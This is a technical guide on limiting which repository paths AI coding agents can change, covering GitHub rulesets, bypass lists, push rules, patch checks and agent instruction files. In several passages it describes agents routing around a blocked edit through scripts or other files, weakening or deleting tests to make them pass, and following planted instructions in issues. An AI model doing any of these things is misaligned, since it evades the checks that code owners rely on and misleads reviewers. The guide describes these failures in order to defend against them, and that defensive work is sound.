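A bypass list names the roles, teams and apps that don't have to follow a ruleset. According to GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, the list can include repository administrators. If it is empty, the ruleset applies to administrators too, whereas branch protection rules exempt them by default. Administrators can still edit the ruleset, but that is a more deliberate step than clicking "Merge".

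The list covers the whole ruleset. An administrator can't excuse an app from one rule in it while holding the app to the others. They can only choose how the bypass works:

- "Always allow" lets the app push directly to the branch as well as merge without meeting the rules.
- "For pull requests only" makes the app open a pull request, which leaves a record, but the app can then merge it without the required approvals.
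- "Exempt", which GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced for trusted automation that makes many changes, skips the rules silently. An ordinary bypass requires an explicit action and leaves prominent signs in the audit records.

A reasonable exemption for a coding agent can cover too many rules. In November 2025, Copilot couldn't sign its commits, and GitHub automatically disabled it in any repository whose rules it couldn't follow. A company that required signatures had to give up either the rule or the agent. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* offered another option, adding Copilot to a ruleset's bypass list. This exempts the agent from every rule in the ruleset, although GitHub described it as an exemption from "specific rules" that would still apply to people.

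Suppose the shop has one ruleset for `main` and its release branches. It requires signed commits, a pull request, and the payments team's approval for changes to `src/payments/`. An administrator adds Copilot to the bypass list because of the signing requirement. Copilot then no longer needs the payments team's approval either, although nobody intended that and the reviewer entry looks the same as before.

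The exemption alone wouldn't let Copilot put unapproved code on `main`, because the cloud agent still can't push or merge there. Release branches are more exposed. Someone might open a pull request to merge `releases/2.1` back into `main` and mention Copilot in a comment to get a failing test fixed. By default, the agent would push its fix directly to `releases/2.1`. The ruleset would normally reject that push, but Copilot is exempt, so the fix could go into the release without the payments team's approval.

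Two rulesets solve this problem. The first contains the signing rule and has Copilot on its bypass list. The second requires a pull request, code owner approval and the payments team's approval, and its bypass list is empty. GitHub applies both rulesets, so Copilot can bypass the signing rule but still has to meet the second ruleset's requirements.

Honeydew recommends the same separation to its customers. Its app needs to bypass an automatic validation check, so Honeydew tells them to put that check in one ruleset and the folder approvals in another. If the app could bypass both, it would merge pull requests automatically and the approval requirement would never apply. As a side effect, the second ruleset blocks direct pushes to the whole branch, even for folders that need no approval.

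The original reason for exempting Copilot no longer applies. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April that the agent signs every commit and works in repositories that require signatures. The announcement doesn't mention removing exemptions that administrators already granted, so a company that added one in November should check whether it is still there. GitHub warns that Copilot may still fail other rules about commit metadata, such as a required format for commit messages. An exemption from one of those rules also belongs in a separate ruleset.

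Exemptions matter more for software that can merge pull requests. Mintlify, which hosts documentation for software companies, asks customers who want automatic merging to let its app bypass every ruleset that targets the branch they publish from, including organisation-wide rulesets. Without the bypass, its workflow opens a pull request but doesn't merge it. If the shop keeps its documentation in the same repository as its payments code, the bypass also exempts the app from needing the payments team's approval. Under GitHub's rules, a separate ruleset that only requires approval for payments files shouldn't block a change to the help pages, so the shop could try leaving Mintlify off that ruleset's bypass list.

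GitHub's Copilot app can also merge pull requests. GitHub says that when the Agent Merge feature is on, an agent fixes whatever is blocking a pull request and merges it "as soon as GitHub allows". If the only obstacle is a failing test, the agent may be able to clear it within minutes. If the ruleset requires approval from the payments team, the merge has to wait for a person, unless the merging account can bypass the ruleset.

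Some merge tools check for required approvals themselves. Mergify's *Honor GitHub ruleset required reviewers* announced that its merging service now waits for approval from a team required by a ruleset only when a pull request changes files that match that team's patterns. This is useful for scheduling merges, but if such a tool is on the bypass list, GitHub no longer enforces the approval, so it depends on the tool's own check.

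Agents that work through a developer's account, such as Claude Code and Codex, don't appear on a bypass list under their own names, but they can use the developer's exemption. If the list includes the administrator role with "Always allow", an agent using an administrator's credentials could push a payments change directly to `main`. The shop can prevent this by leaving administrators off the list for path approvals, or by having them run agents from a second account that has only write access.

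## Refusing a change outright: at the push, in the agent's tooling, and by instruction

Under a reviewer rule, an agent can still draft any change to `src/payments/`, and the payments team decides whether to merge it. For a few files, a team may want to block even the draft. GitHub's server can reject the push that contains it, or the team can withhold a permission the agent would need. The software that runs the agent can also check its changes before they reach the server. The easiest option is to tell the agent not to change the files.

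### Blocking a path at the push

The push ruleset setting for this is called "Restrict file paths". It holds up to 200 entries of up to 200 characters each, and GitHub rejects any push with a commit that changes a matching file. An entry can be an exact path or an fnmatch pattern such as `test/demo/**/*`, which covers everything under `test/demo/`. An administrator can fill in the setting on GitHub's website or send the ruleset to GitHub as JSON:

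```json
{
  "name": "No workflow changes",
  "target": "push",
  "enforcement": "active",
  "rules": [
    {
      "type": "file_path_restriction",
      "parameters": {
        "restricted_file_paths": [".github/workflows/*"]
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

GitHub only runs workflow files that are directly in this directory, so a single asterisk is enough.

Suppose the shop asks an agent to test the discount field every night. The agent writes the test, fixes a small bug in `web/` and adds a schedule to `.github/workflows/test.yml`. GitHub rejects the whole push, including the test and the bug fix. The security team never gets a diff to review, because the commit can't reach the server. The agent has to remove the workflow edit from its commits before it can push the rest of its work. Undoing the edit in a new commit probably wouldn't help, because the push would still contain the earlier one.

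The ruleset would also reject the same edit from a web developer, or from anyone else who isn't on its bypass list. A security engineer who is on the list has to make the change, perhaps from a patch that somebody pastes into an issue. Workflow files often need routine changes. For example, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, edits them when a ready-made step they use has a new version, so it would presumably need an exemption too.

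GitHub also applies a push ruleset to the repository's entire fork network, and only people who are exempt in the original repository are exempt in a fork. An employee who forks the shop's repository can't use their control of the fork to exempt their agent.

Push rulesets require a paid plan and work only in private repositories and internal ones, which are open to everyone in a company. They aren't available in public repositories, where a stranger can most easily plant an instruction in an issue. GitHub doesn't explain the restriction. A plausible reason is that push rulesets also apply to a repository's forks, which in a public project belong to strangers.

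A misspelt entry lets changes through. If an administrator types `.github/workflow/*` instead of `.github/workflows/*`, the pattern is valid but matches nothing, and the ruleset still looks active. On the Team plan, a ruleset is either active or disabled, so administrators can't trial it as they can a reviewer entry, by setting the required approvals to zero and watching what the entry catches. The simplest test is to push a harmless edit to a workflow from an account that isn't exempt.

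### Exceptions for paths

Until August 2026, an administrator who wanted to exempt one file from a push rule had to relax the rule for everyone or enforce it outside GitHub. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* announced a list of "Allowed exceptions" that the rule skips. The feature is still in public preview and works for restrictions on file paths and file size.

GitHub's example blocks JAR files, which are packaged Java programs, everywhere except `**/gradle/wrapper/*.jar`. Many Java projects keep one small JAR there to download their build tool, Gradle. A reviewer can't read a JAR in a diff, so it makes sense to block the rest. But the exception is broader than necessary, because it allows a JAR of any name in any `gradle/wrapper/` directory, including one that an agent has just created. A project with a single wrapper could list `gradle/wrapper/gradle-wrapper.jar`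 instead.

A bypass lets certain people change any restricted file, while an exception lets everybody change certain files. The shop could block `.github/**/*` and make an exception for `.github/ISSUE_TEMPLATE/*`, which holds the forms that customers fill in to report bugs. Agents and web developers could then edit the forms but not the workflows.

GitHub checks the patterns when an administrator saves the ruleset. This should catch a malformed pattern, but it can't detect a valid one that allows more than its author intended.

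### The permission to write workflow files

A program that can push code to the rest of a GitHub repository still needs a separate permission, called `workflows`, to change files in `.github/workflows/`. A team can therefore protect that directory by leaving the permission out of the agent's credentials.

By default, an agent that runs inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can't push a workflow change to any branch, including in public repositories. GitHub gives each Actions run a temporary token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that this token can't have the `workflows` permission. To push workflow changes, the run needs a token from a GitHub App, which is a registered program with its own identity and permissions.

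Agents on a developer's own machine are harder to limit this way, because they normally push with the developer's credentials. A classic personal access token has a matching `workflow` scope, which the developer can leave off. But many developers connect to GitHub with an SSH key, which has no scopes. If Claude Code pushes with such a key, it can change any workflow the developer can.

GitHub's `workflows` permission protects only the `.github/workflows` directory. There is no equivalent permission for other directories, such as `payments`, and write access covers the rest of the repository. If `test.yml` runs a script in `scripts/` every night, an agent that can't edit `test.yml` may still be able to change what the workflow does by editing that script.

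### Checking the patch after the agent has finished

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a tool for running agents such as Copilot, Claude and Codex inside GitHub Actions. A team might use it to have an agent update the documentation every night. Nobody is watching at that hour, so the tool is designed not to trust the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* says the tool's engineers assume an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't.

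The agent therefore never gets a credential that can write to the repository. Its changes reach GitHub in four steps:

1. The agent works with read-only access and makes its commits in a temporary copy of the repository.
2. The tool exports those commits as a patch, a file that lists the changes line by line.
3. After the agent exits, a separate job with write permission checks which files the patch changes.
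4. If the patch passes, the job applies it to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens a pull request, as a draft unless the team has chosen otherwise.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires that the agent have no way to obtain the second job's credentials. An attacker who takes over the agent with a planted instruction gains read access and can propose a patch, but must still get it past the job that checks it. With a push ruleset, by contrast, the agent holds a working credential, and the protection depends on the server rejecting the push.

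The job compares the patch with a list of protected files. An early version, which GitHub (2026) wrote in March, covered only package manifests, the files that list which outside software a project installs. The list is now much longer:

- package manifests and lockfiles for a dozen or so language tools, such as `package.json`, `go.mod` and `requirements.txt`, in any directory
- instruction files for agents, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`
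- `CODEOWNERS`, and `DESIGN.md`, which holds design guidance for agents
- common documents such as `README.md`, `CONTRIBUTING.md` and `SECURITY.md`, because agents often read them as background
- everything in `.github/` and in any other top-level directory whose name starts with a dot

The last entry covers directories that don't exist yet. If a new coding tool keeps its settings in `.newtool/`, the job protects them from the first day without anyone having to add a line.

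The settings for an agentic workflow are in `.github/`, so an agent can't loosen its own limits for the next run as long as the team blocks changes to protected files.

### Four policies for a protected file

In the worked example, the agent's pull request changed the session code, a database script, the readme and a workflow file. Two of these, `README.md` and `.github/workflows/test.yml`, are on the default list. The login and payments code is not, so the tool would give a corrected typo in the readme more scrutiny than a rewritten payment script. The list covers files that affect the agent, the build or the repository's security in almost any project, but it can't cover the directories that matter to one particular project.

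What happens next depends on the policy that the team has chosen in the `protected-files` setting.

| Policy | What the job does with the agent's change | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| `blocked` | Reports a failure and opens no pull request | Read the report, then redo the task or loosen the policy |
| `fallback-to-issue` | Opens an issue that explains how to turn the change into a pull request | Review the change, then create the pull request or drop it |
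| `request_review` | Opens the pull request with a warning that lists the two protected files | Check those files before merging |
| `allowed` | Opens the pull request as usual | Nothing beyond the normal review |

All four treat the patch as a whole. `blocked` rejects the session code along with the workflow file. Under the last two, the push would still fail unless the job had the `workflows` permission, because the patch includes a workflow file.

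When the job blocks a patch, it lists the files in a failure report and includes a snippet for switching to `fallback-to-issue`. This helps someone who chose `blocked` without much thought, but a maintainer may also paste the snippet in just to get a nightly job working again, which loosens the policy for every protected file. A narrower fix is to exclude one file from the list, such as `CHANGELOG.md` if the agent maintains the changelog, and keep the policy for the rest.

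GitHub's documentation and code differ on which policy applies if a team doesn't choose one. The reference documentation marks `blocked` as the default and doesn't list `request_review`. However, GitHub's *Add request_review protected-files mode for create_pull_request* (2026), a code change that a maintainer merged on 22 May, added `request_review` and made it the default for new pull requests. The code determines what happens, so `request_review` is most likely the current default for new pull requests. The change didn't affect how agents push to existing pull requests, where the default is still `blocked`.

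`request_review` is a much weaker control. The job was originally going to submit a "request changes" review, which can block a merge on a protected branch. But GitHub doesn't let an account request changes on its own pull request, and the same job opens and reviews the pull request. The final code posts an ordinary comment in that case. A comment can't block a merge, so the only protections left are the warning, the draft status and any conditions on the base branch.

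Copilot wrote this change, and it became the default because a maintainer asked for that in a one-line comment. The change went from first commits to merge in less than seven hours. Opening the pull request with a warning is defensible, since blocking a run overnight helps nobody. But it fits awkwardly with the tool's specification, which calls for rejecting an operation that breaks a constraint rather than continuing with less security. A team that relied on the old default would presumably have gone from a block to a warning after updating the tool. Writing `protected-files: blocked` in the settings keeps the block regardless of the default.

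### Listing what the agent may change

A team can't protect `src/payments/` by adding it to the default list, because GitHub documents a way to remove entries but none to add them. It can use the `allowed-files` setting, which works the other way round. Once a team sets it, every file in the patch must match one of its patterns, and the job refuses the patch if any file doesn't. For an agent that maintains the help pages, the shop could write:

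```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    allowed-files:
      - docs/**
    protected-files: blocked
```

An agent restricted to a narrow allowlist can't change the payments code, the login code or a directory that somebody creates next month. An allowlist suits an agent with one narrow job. An agent that fixes whatever bug comes up would need a list covering most of the codebase, and keeping that list accurate would be tedious.

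The two settings are independent, and a patch has to pass both. One of GitHub's own examples limits an agent to `.changeset/**`, where some JavaScript projects keep notes for the next release. But `.changeset/` is a top-level directory whose name starts with a dot, so it is also on the protected list. By the rules in the same documentation, the example would fail unless the team also excluded the directory or set `protected-files` to `allowed`.

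Letting an agent maintain workflow files takes even more configuration, so it would be hard to do by accident. GitHub's example supplies a GitHub App, requests the `workflows` permission with `allow-workflows: true`, limits the agent to `.github/workflows/*.lock.yml` and sets `protected-files` to `allowed`. If the App is missing, the tool reports an error when it compiles the workflow.

A third setting, `excluded-files`, looks similar but makes the tool remove matching files from the patch before the job checks it. The tool then opens the pull request with the remaining files. GitHub intends this setting for generated files. If the shop excluded `src/payments/**`, the discount task would produce a pull request with a new checkout field but no change to the price calculation. A reviewer might think the agent had made a mistake, or might not notice the omission.

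Patterns in `allowed-files` match the full path, so `*.json` covers only JSON files in the top-level directory, whereas in `CODEOWNERS` it covers JSON files in every directory. Someone who writes `allowed-files` patterns as they would in `CODEOWNERS` will allow too few files. This mistake is safe but annoying, because the job will refuse a patch it should have accepted.

The tool also blocks changes when it can't interpret the policy. Several repositories can share one workflow and pass in their own value for `protected-files`. If one of them passes `allow` instead of `allowed`, the job treats the unknown value as `blocked`, and a developer has a failed run to investigate. In `CODEOWNERS`, by contrast, a line that names a team without write access leaves the files with no owner, and the pull request can go ahead.

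These checks apply only to agents that a team runs through Agentic Workflows. They don't apply when a developer runs Codex on a laptop and pushes the result.

### File rules inside the agent

Some agents have their own restrictions on files. Copilot apparently can't edit `.github/agents/`, where a team keeps the files that define its custom agents. A user on GitHub's forum asked *Why is Copilot now prohibited from modifying files under .github/agents?*, and other users replied that the restriction is built in and stops an agent from rewriting its own instructions. One wrote that nobody can turn it off, and suggested having Copilot write the new version somewhere else, then moving it by hand. These answers come from users, so the details may be wrong, but the suggestion is sound because whoever moves the file has a chance to read it first.

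Claude Code lets a team write its own list. Its settings file can deny a particular tool access to particular paths:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit(/src/payments/**)"]
  }
}
```

This rule stops Claude Code's editing tools from changing anything in the payments directory. The agent finds this out the first time it tries, perhaps a minute into the task, and can tell the developer before it builds anything that depends on the blocked change.

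An agent that can't use its editor on a file can still change it from the command line by writing and running a short script. The operating system will allow this unless a sandbox also blocks the write. The agent may do this without malice, because it mistakes the refusal for a technical fault and looks for another way to finish. GitHub's engineers warn that agents "are determined to accomplish their tasks by any means", which is one reason Agentic Workflows keeps extensive logs of what agents do.

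Local rules also depend on the machine. A team can give everybody the same rules by committing the settings to the repository as `.claude/settings.json`, but an agent or a developer might then edit that file. Companies can install central settings that developers can't override, but even these apply only to Claude Code and have no effect if a developer switches to Cursor.

### OpenClaw's instruction to stay away from security files

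OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that runs on its users' own devices, can't use a push ruleset because its repository is public. Its maintainers also have an unusually large number of contributors to manage. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the repository had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks by 26 August, nine months after it began as a weekend project.

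Like many projects, OpenClaw has an `AGENTS.md` file of instructions that coding agents read when they start work. On 14 March, Vincent Koc made a security team the owner of the project's sensitive paths and, in the same change, added a rule for agents. The rule, in OpenClaw's *Repository Guidelines* (2026), was that agents should treat files with security-focused owners "as restricted surfaces, not drive-by cleanup", and should not edit them unless a listed owner had explicitly asked for the change or was already reviewing it with the agent.

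The last phrase suggests that the maintainers were worried about incidental edits. An agent fixing a bug often tidies nearby code, and each such edit to a security file would send the security team another pull request to read. An instruction can prevent this work, saving both the agent's time and the owner's, whereas a push rule or a required approval acts only after the agent has done it.

OpenClaw's guidelines still had the strict wording on 20 March, but the project later relaxed it. A later version, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.MD*, allows agents to do maintenance, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and tests in owned files. Agents need a request or review from a listed owner only for larger changes to behaviour or the product, and for changes that affect security or ownership. A copy of the file from May has the same rule in fewer words.

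Part of the change may be editing. The file shrank from 34 kilobytes in mid-March to about 16 in the later version, which includes an instruction to write in "telegraph style". But the new rule also permits things that the old one forbade. Someone probably found that asking an owner before every small fix was too slow, though the project doesn't give a reason.

The strict rule required the agent to look up a path in `CODEOWNERS`, which is a fairly mechanical check. The looser one requires it to judge whether its own change is maintenance or affects security, which is hard even for people. For example, moving a permission check from one function to another looks like refactoring, but it can open a security hole if other code calls the first function directly. The agents most likely to make that mistake are also the most likely to classify the change as harmless.

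Both versions also depend on the agent knowing who is asking. Someone could write "the security team has approved this" in an issue, and the agent would have only that text as evidence. Another line in the later file handles this better by reserving version changes of one dependency, Carbon, for a single named person and requiring the agent to verify that person's identity with `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. This is still an instruction, but following it gives the agent evidence that a stranger can't type into an issue.

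An instruction in `AGENTS.md` remains a request because nothing blocks the edit if the agent ignores it. The model reads the file along with the task, the code and the rest of the session, and may overlook one line among several hundred or give more weight to a user who wants the bug fixed now. Some tools don't read `AGENTS.md` at all. Claude Code looks for `CLAUDE.md`, so OpenClaw asks contributors to add a link with that name beside every new `AGENTS.md`. Anyone who forks the project can also delete the rule from their copy before starting their agent.

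The maintainers can still require the security team's approval before a merge. The instruction then mainly reduces the number of pull requests that reach the team.

### How the refusals compare

| Control | Whom it binds | When it acts | What the agent learns | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push ruleset | Everyone who isn't exempt, in private and internal repositories and their forks | When commits reach the server | An error, while it can still revise its commits | An exempt person has to push every change |
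| Withheld `workflows` permission | Whoever uses that credential | When commits reach the server | An error, as above | Someone else has to push workflow changes |
| File checks in Agentic Workflows | Agents that the tool runs | After the agent exits, before the push | Nothing during that run | A finished run may go to waste |
| Local deny rule | One kind of agent, where the settings apply | At the edit | A refusal at the first attempt | The developer has to make the edit, or change the rule |
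| Instruction in `AGENTS.md` | Nobody, though most agents will try to comply | Before the edit | The rule and, if the authors give it, the reason | Small, apart from questions to owners |

An early refusal saves effort, but it also leaves the agent time to look for a way round it. Suppose a push ruleset rejects a push that adds a nightly test because it edits `test.yml`. A sensible agent removes that edit, pushes the rest and tells the developer that somebody must add the schedule. Another agent might notice that `test.yml` already runs `scripts/test.sh` and put the new behaviour there. The second push succeeds and the tests pass. The pull request now changes the automation through a file that the security team doesn't own, so the team may never see the change.

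An agent in Agentic Workflows has no such opportunity, because it has already exited when the job rejects its patch. The drawback is that it may spend an hour on a patch that was never going to be accepted. If the tool posts the failure report as an issue, an agent in a later run could also read it and try a different route.

Error messages matter more for agents than they used to for people. A developer who gets a puzzling rejection will ask a colleague. An agent will more likely treat it as a bug to solve, and an error that names only the forbidden path gives it no reason to stop. The shop can supply the reason in advance by adding two lines to `AGENTS.md`:

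```
GitHub rejects pushes that change .github/workflows/.
If a task needs such a change, describe it in the pull request and do not move it to another file.
```

The ruleset enforces the first line, but the agent might still ignore the second. An agent that follows both will push the test and the bug fix on its first attempt, and the security engineer will get a written request for the schedule.

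## Which paths to protect, and what a path cannot show

Code owner files, reviewer rules and push rules depend on somebody choosing the right paths. Most teams start by protecting the same few kinds of file, and protecting each kind guards against a different harm.

### The usual candidates

Build workflows often have access to secrets, such as the key used to deploy new versions of the shop to its servers. Anyone who can edit the workflow can add a line that sends the key somewhere else. Microsoft's training page *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* tells teams to treat a workflow that uses production secrets as a critical risk.

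Workflows also run the tests, so a pull request that edits one can weaken its own checks. GitHub identifies a required check by its name, so if an agent removes the payments tests from a job but keeps the job's name, the check still passes. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) calls this a circular verification failure, because the passing check is no longer independent evidence that the code works. The paper recommends code owners and a ban on automatic merging for `.github/workflows/`, `terraform/` and `k8s/`. Teams usually keep their server settings in the last two.

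Adding one line to a dependency manifest, such as `package.json`, can bring in thousands of lines of code that nobody on the team has read, while the reviewer sees only a name and a version number.

In login and payments code, a small mistake can let a stranger into an account or charge a customer twice. Database migrations are dangerous because they are hard to undo. An online shop can fix a broken checkout page by restoring the previous version, but if a script deletes a column of delivery addresses, the shop has to recover them from a backup, which won't include addresses from the latest orders.

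Tests and quality thresholds are worth protecting because an agent can finish a task by weakening them. *Testing with Coding Agents* cites cases in which agents made failing tests pass by changing the expected values or deleting the tests. A threshold is even easier to weaken. If the build fails when tests run less than 80% of the code, changing 80 to 70 in a settings file can make it pass.

Companies disagree about how risky test changes are. Vercel, which hosts websites, uses a language model to sort pull requests by risk. According to Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the model should label tests low risk, alongside documentation and styling. Meta won't merge changes from an automated coding task without human review if the task's name contains "test". Both positions make sense, because adding a test rarely does harm but weakening one can.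 Both kinds of edit may be in the same file, so the file's path doesn't show which one was made.

Protecting every test would also create a lot of review work. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that about half of the agent pull requests that changed code also changed tests. The shop would do better to protect the threshold settings and a few tests it depends on most, such as those for refunds.

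Files that instruct agents affect every later session that reads them. GitHub advises requiring code owner approval for changes to Copilot's configuration, including its settings for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools such as a database or an issue tracker. A change to these settings could connect the agent to a server that the company doesn't control. GitHub also lets administrators give Copilot secrets for its MCP connections, so the agent may hold secrets that an attacker would want to steal.

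One easily overlooked file in this group is `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, which prepares the environment in which Copilot works. Developers can set its permissions, and GitHub asks companies to encourage developers to grant as few as possible. Making the security team the file's owner would help enforce this.

The default list in GitHub Agentic Workflows is a good start for workflows, manifests and agent instructions, but a team has to find its own login code, payments code and migrations.

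### The assumptions behind path protection

The argument for protecting paths depends on three assumptions:

1. Most serious harm comes from a few parts of the code that the team can name in advance.
2. A change that causes such harm edits a file in one of those parts.
3. The owner who reviews the change can recognise the harm.

Whether owners recognise harm depends on how they review. A team can test the other two assumptions against its own code. Four ordinary changes show where those assumptions fail.

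Suppose the shop's login code uses a shared helper function in `src/utils/text.ts` to tidy email addresses before it looks up an account. Customers have been signing up twice for a discount by adding a plus sign and a word to their address, so someone asks an agent to stop them. The agent changes the function to remove the plus sign and the word after it, so `anna+shop@example.com` and `anna@example.com` now lead to the same account. Some mail providers treat those as two separate mailboxes, so one customer could get into another's account.

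The change harms the login system, which the team had listed, even though the agent never edited `src/auth/`. In the worked example's `CODEOWNERS` file, `src/utils/text.ts` matches only the `*` line, so the platform team approves a sensible-looking change to a text function and the identity team is not notified. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), which defines what a security review of a pull request should find, says that the vulnerability may not be visible in the diff and that a reviewer may have to read unchanged code elsewhere to locate it.

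The shop could add the helper to the protected list, but login code uses many helpers, and those use others. A better defence is a test in `src/auth/` that checks that the two addresses still lead to two accounts. The agent's change would fail the test, and the agent couldn't rewrite the test without the identity team's approval. A path rule can protect behaviour this way only where somebody has written a test for it. Moran found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java projects and only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines.

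A rule on `src/payments/` doesn't cover payments code in other directories. An agent building subscriptions in `src/subscriptions/` might copy the card-charging function there instead of calling the original, and the pull request would change no protected file. If an agent moves a file out of `src/payments/`, the payments team may get to approve the move, but the new directory's rules apply to later edits.

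**Generated files.** If a program writes the files in a protected directory, a person who approves them is reviewing the program's output. The decision that matters was made in the program or its input, which may be outside that directory. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that 472 of 1,259 performance fixes by agents changed test files. Most of the test files that OpenAI's Codex modified were golden files, which store a program's expected output, and Codex had regenerated them in a single repository, `mochilang/mochi`. Requiring an expert to read each one would waste a lot of time, but ignoring them isn't safe either, because a regenerated golden file records whatever the program now produces, including a wrong answer. It makes more sense to protect the generator and its input, and to check automatically that the committed files match what the generator produces.

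If an agent corrects "recieve" in a comment in `src/auth/session.ts`, the identity team has to approve the change, even though it doesn't affect how the program behaves. GitHub compares only file names with the patterns, so the rule can't make an exception for comments. Such an exception would also carry some risk, because some comments control tools and others could contain a planted instruction for an agent. For example, `// eslint-disable-next-line` turns off a code check for the line below it.

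A path rule therefore works best for code that does its whole job in one place. This is mostly true of workflows and migrations, since an agent can hardly change the database's structure through the normal process without adding a migration. It is much less true of login behaviour, because so much other code can affect it.

### Forbidden lists and allowed lists

With a forbidden list, an agent can change any path that isn't listed, while an allowed list, such as the `allowed-files` setting, limits it to the paths that are. The difference matters most for files created after the list was written.

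GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes the same problem with an assistant's runtime settings rather than files in a repository. OpenClaw's developers kept a list by hand of settings that the model must not change. The list fell behind as the program gained new settings, which left some sensitive ones open to the model. Someone who had taken control of the model, for instance through a planted instruction, could have made unsafe changes that survived a restart. The advisory rates the vulnerability as high severity.

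The developers replaced the forbidden list with a short allowed list, and the program now rejects any other change the model attempts. An omission from the list now blocks a change instead of letting it through, so the guard fails closed rather than open.

In the shop's repository, a forbidden list that contains `src/payments/` won't cover `src/giftcards/` when somebody creates it next month. Nobody will get an error, so the gap could last for years. With an allowed list, the first agent to edit the new directory is blocked, and the developer who started the agent will report the problem the same day.

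Those complaints also weaken allowed lists, because a developer whose agent is blocked three times in a week will want to add `src/**`, and after that the list protects very little. Neither kind of list would have caught the email change, because any agent working on the shop's code would need access to `src/utils/`.

For required approvals, `CODEOWNERS` can work like an allowlist. The file starts with `* @org/platform`, so every new directory has an owner by default. The team then adds a line without an owner for each directory that anyone may approve, such as `/docs/`. The `*` line must come first because GitHub uses the last line that matches a file. The sample file on Microsoft's training page gets this order wrong. It assigns `/security/`, `/infra/` and `/.github/workflows/` to expert teams, then ends with `* @core-team`, which on GitHub gives every file to the core team.

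### Which files agents change

How much a protected path slows work depends on how often agents change files in it. The best figures are for build settings. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 711,923 file changes by five agents. Only 7,817 of them, about 1.1%, were to CI/CD files, which control automatic building, testing and release. The abstract's figure of 3.25% covers all files in YAML, a common format for settings. The share of pull requests that changed a CI/CD file was higher, at 2,383 of 33,580, or about 7%. Nearly all the changes to these files were for GitHub Actions, so a rule for `.github/workflows/` would have interrupted roughly one agent pull request in fourteen. That seems a small burden for protecting a project's secrets.

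Soualhi and Suleiman counted a wider group of infrastructure files, including server settings and scripts, in 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, drawn from two datasets. In each dataset, about 4.5% of the agent pull requests changed both infrastructure and application code, and another 4.4% to 5.3% changed infrastructure but not application code. In the dataset that included human authors, 3.3% of human pull requests changed both.

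These edits are easy to miss because the typical combined pull request changed only one or two infrastructure files. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 39.9% of agent pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of human ones, so a workflow edit may be in a pull request whose title describes something else. A path rule would still catch the edit. Without one, it often gets no visible scrutiny. In the samples that Soualhi and Suleiman matched for size and type, 43% to 56% of the agents' combined pull requests merged without a review or comment from anyone but the author. The figure for human authors was 19%, though from only 79 pull requests. Someone may have read these pull requests without leaving a review or comment.

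Ghaleb concludes that agents' changes to CI/CD files are as reliable as their other changes. Automatic runs succeeded 75.6% of the time on pull requests that changed GitHub Actions files and 74.9% of the time on other pull requests. These similar rates are weak evidence of safety, because a pull request that edits a workflow may also change what counts as a successful run.

The evidence is less reassuring for dependencies. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for people. Agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. The human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each and the agents' fewer than two,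 so large upgrades by a few people could explain much of that gap.

In 87% of the cases where agents chose a vulnerable package version, a safe version already existed. An automatic scan would probably catch vulnerable versions more reliably than a code owner, who is unlikely to remember which ones have flaws. The owner is more useful for deciding whether the project needs the package at all.

In *AI builds, We Analyze*, Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026) ran a tool that detects quality problems on 945 build files from 387 agent pull requests, before and after each change. The tool found no problems either time in 824 files, new problems in 66, and improvements in 31. Most of the new problems, such as accepting any version of a package, would make a build harder to maintain, but five were passwords or other credentials written into the file.

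Nobody has a comparable count for login or payments code, partly because those directories have no standard names. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and descriptions of 33,596 pull requests by agents for security terms, checked the results by hand, and found that 1,293 (3.85%) were related to security. That figure measures how often agents described their work as security work, so it would leave out the email change, which nobody involved thought had anything to do with security.

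These studies are also less independent than they look. Ghaleb, Singla and colleagues, Ghammam and Almukhtar, and Siddiq and colleagues all drew on AIDev, a collection of agent pull requests from GitHub. In the part of it that Siddiq and colleagues used, 8,913 of the 33,596 came from `mochilang/mochi`, the repository with the regenerated golden files. The data also end in 2025, before most of the growth in agent use. A team can get better numbers from its own history. This command lists the commits that touched the payments directory in the last three months:

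```
git log --since="3 months ago" --oneline -- src/payments
```

### Scoring a change by its predicted risk

The main alternative to path rules is to judge each change by what it does. Meta's Diff Risk Score, for example, is a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident, such as an outage.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, explains how the risk score works. Meta took a language model for code and trained it further on the company's own changes, including their titles, summaries and test plans. It then trained the model on past changes labeled 1 for risky and 0 for not. For a new change, the model predicts the label, and the score is the probability it gives to "1". Abreu's *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* reported an earlier comparison in which generative models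 of this kind did better than simpler statistical ones.

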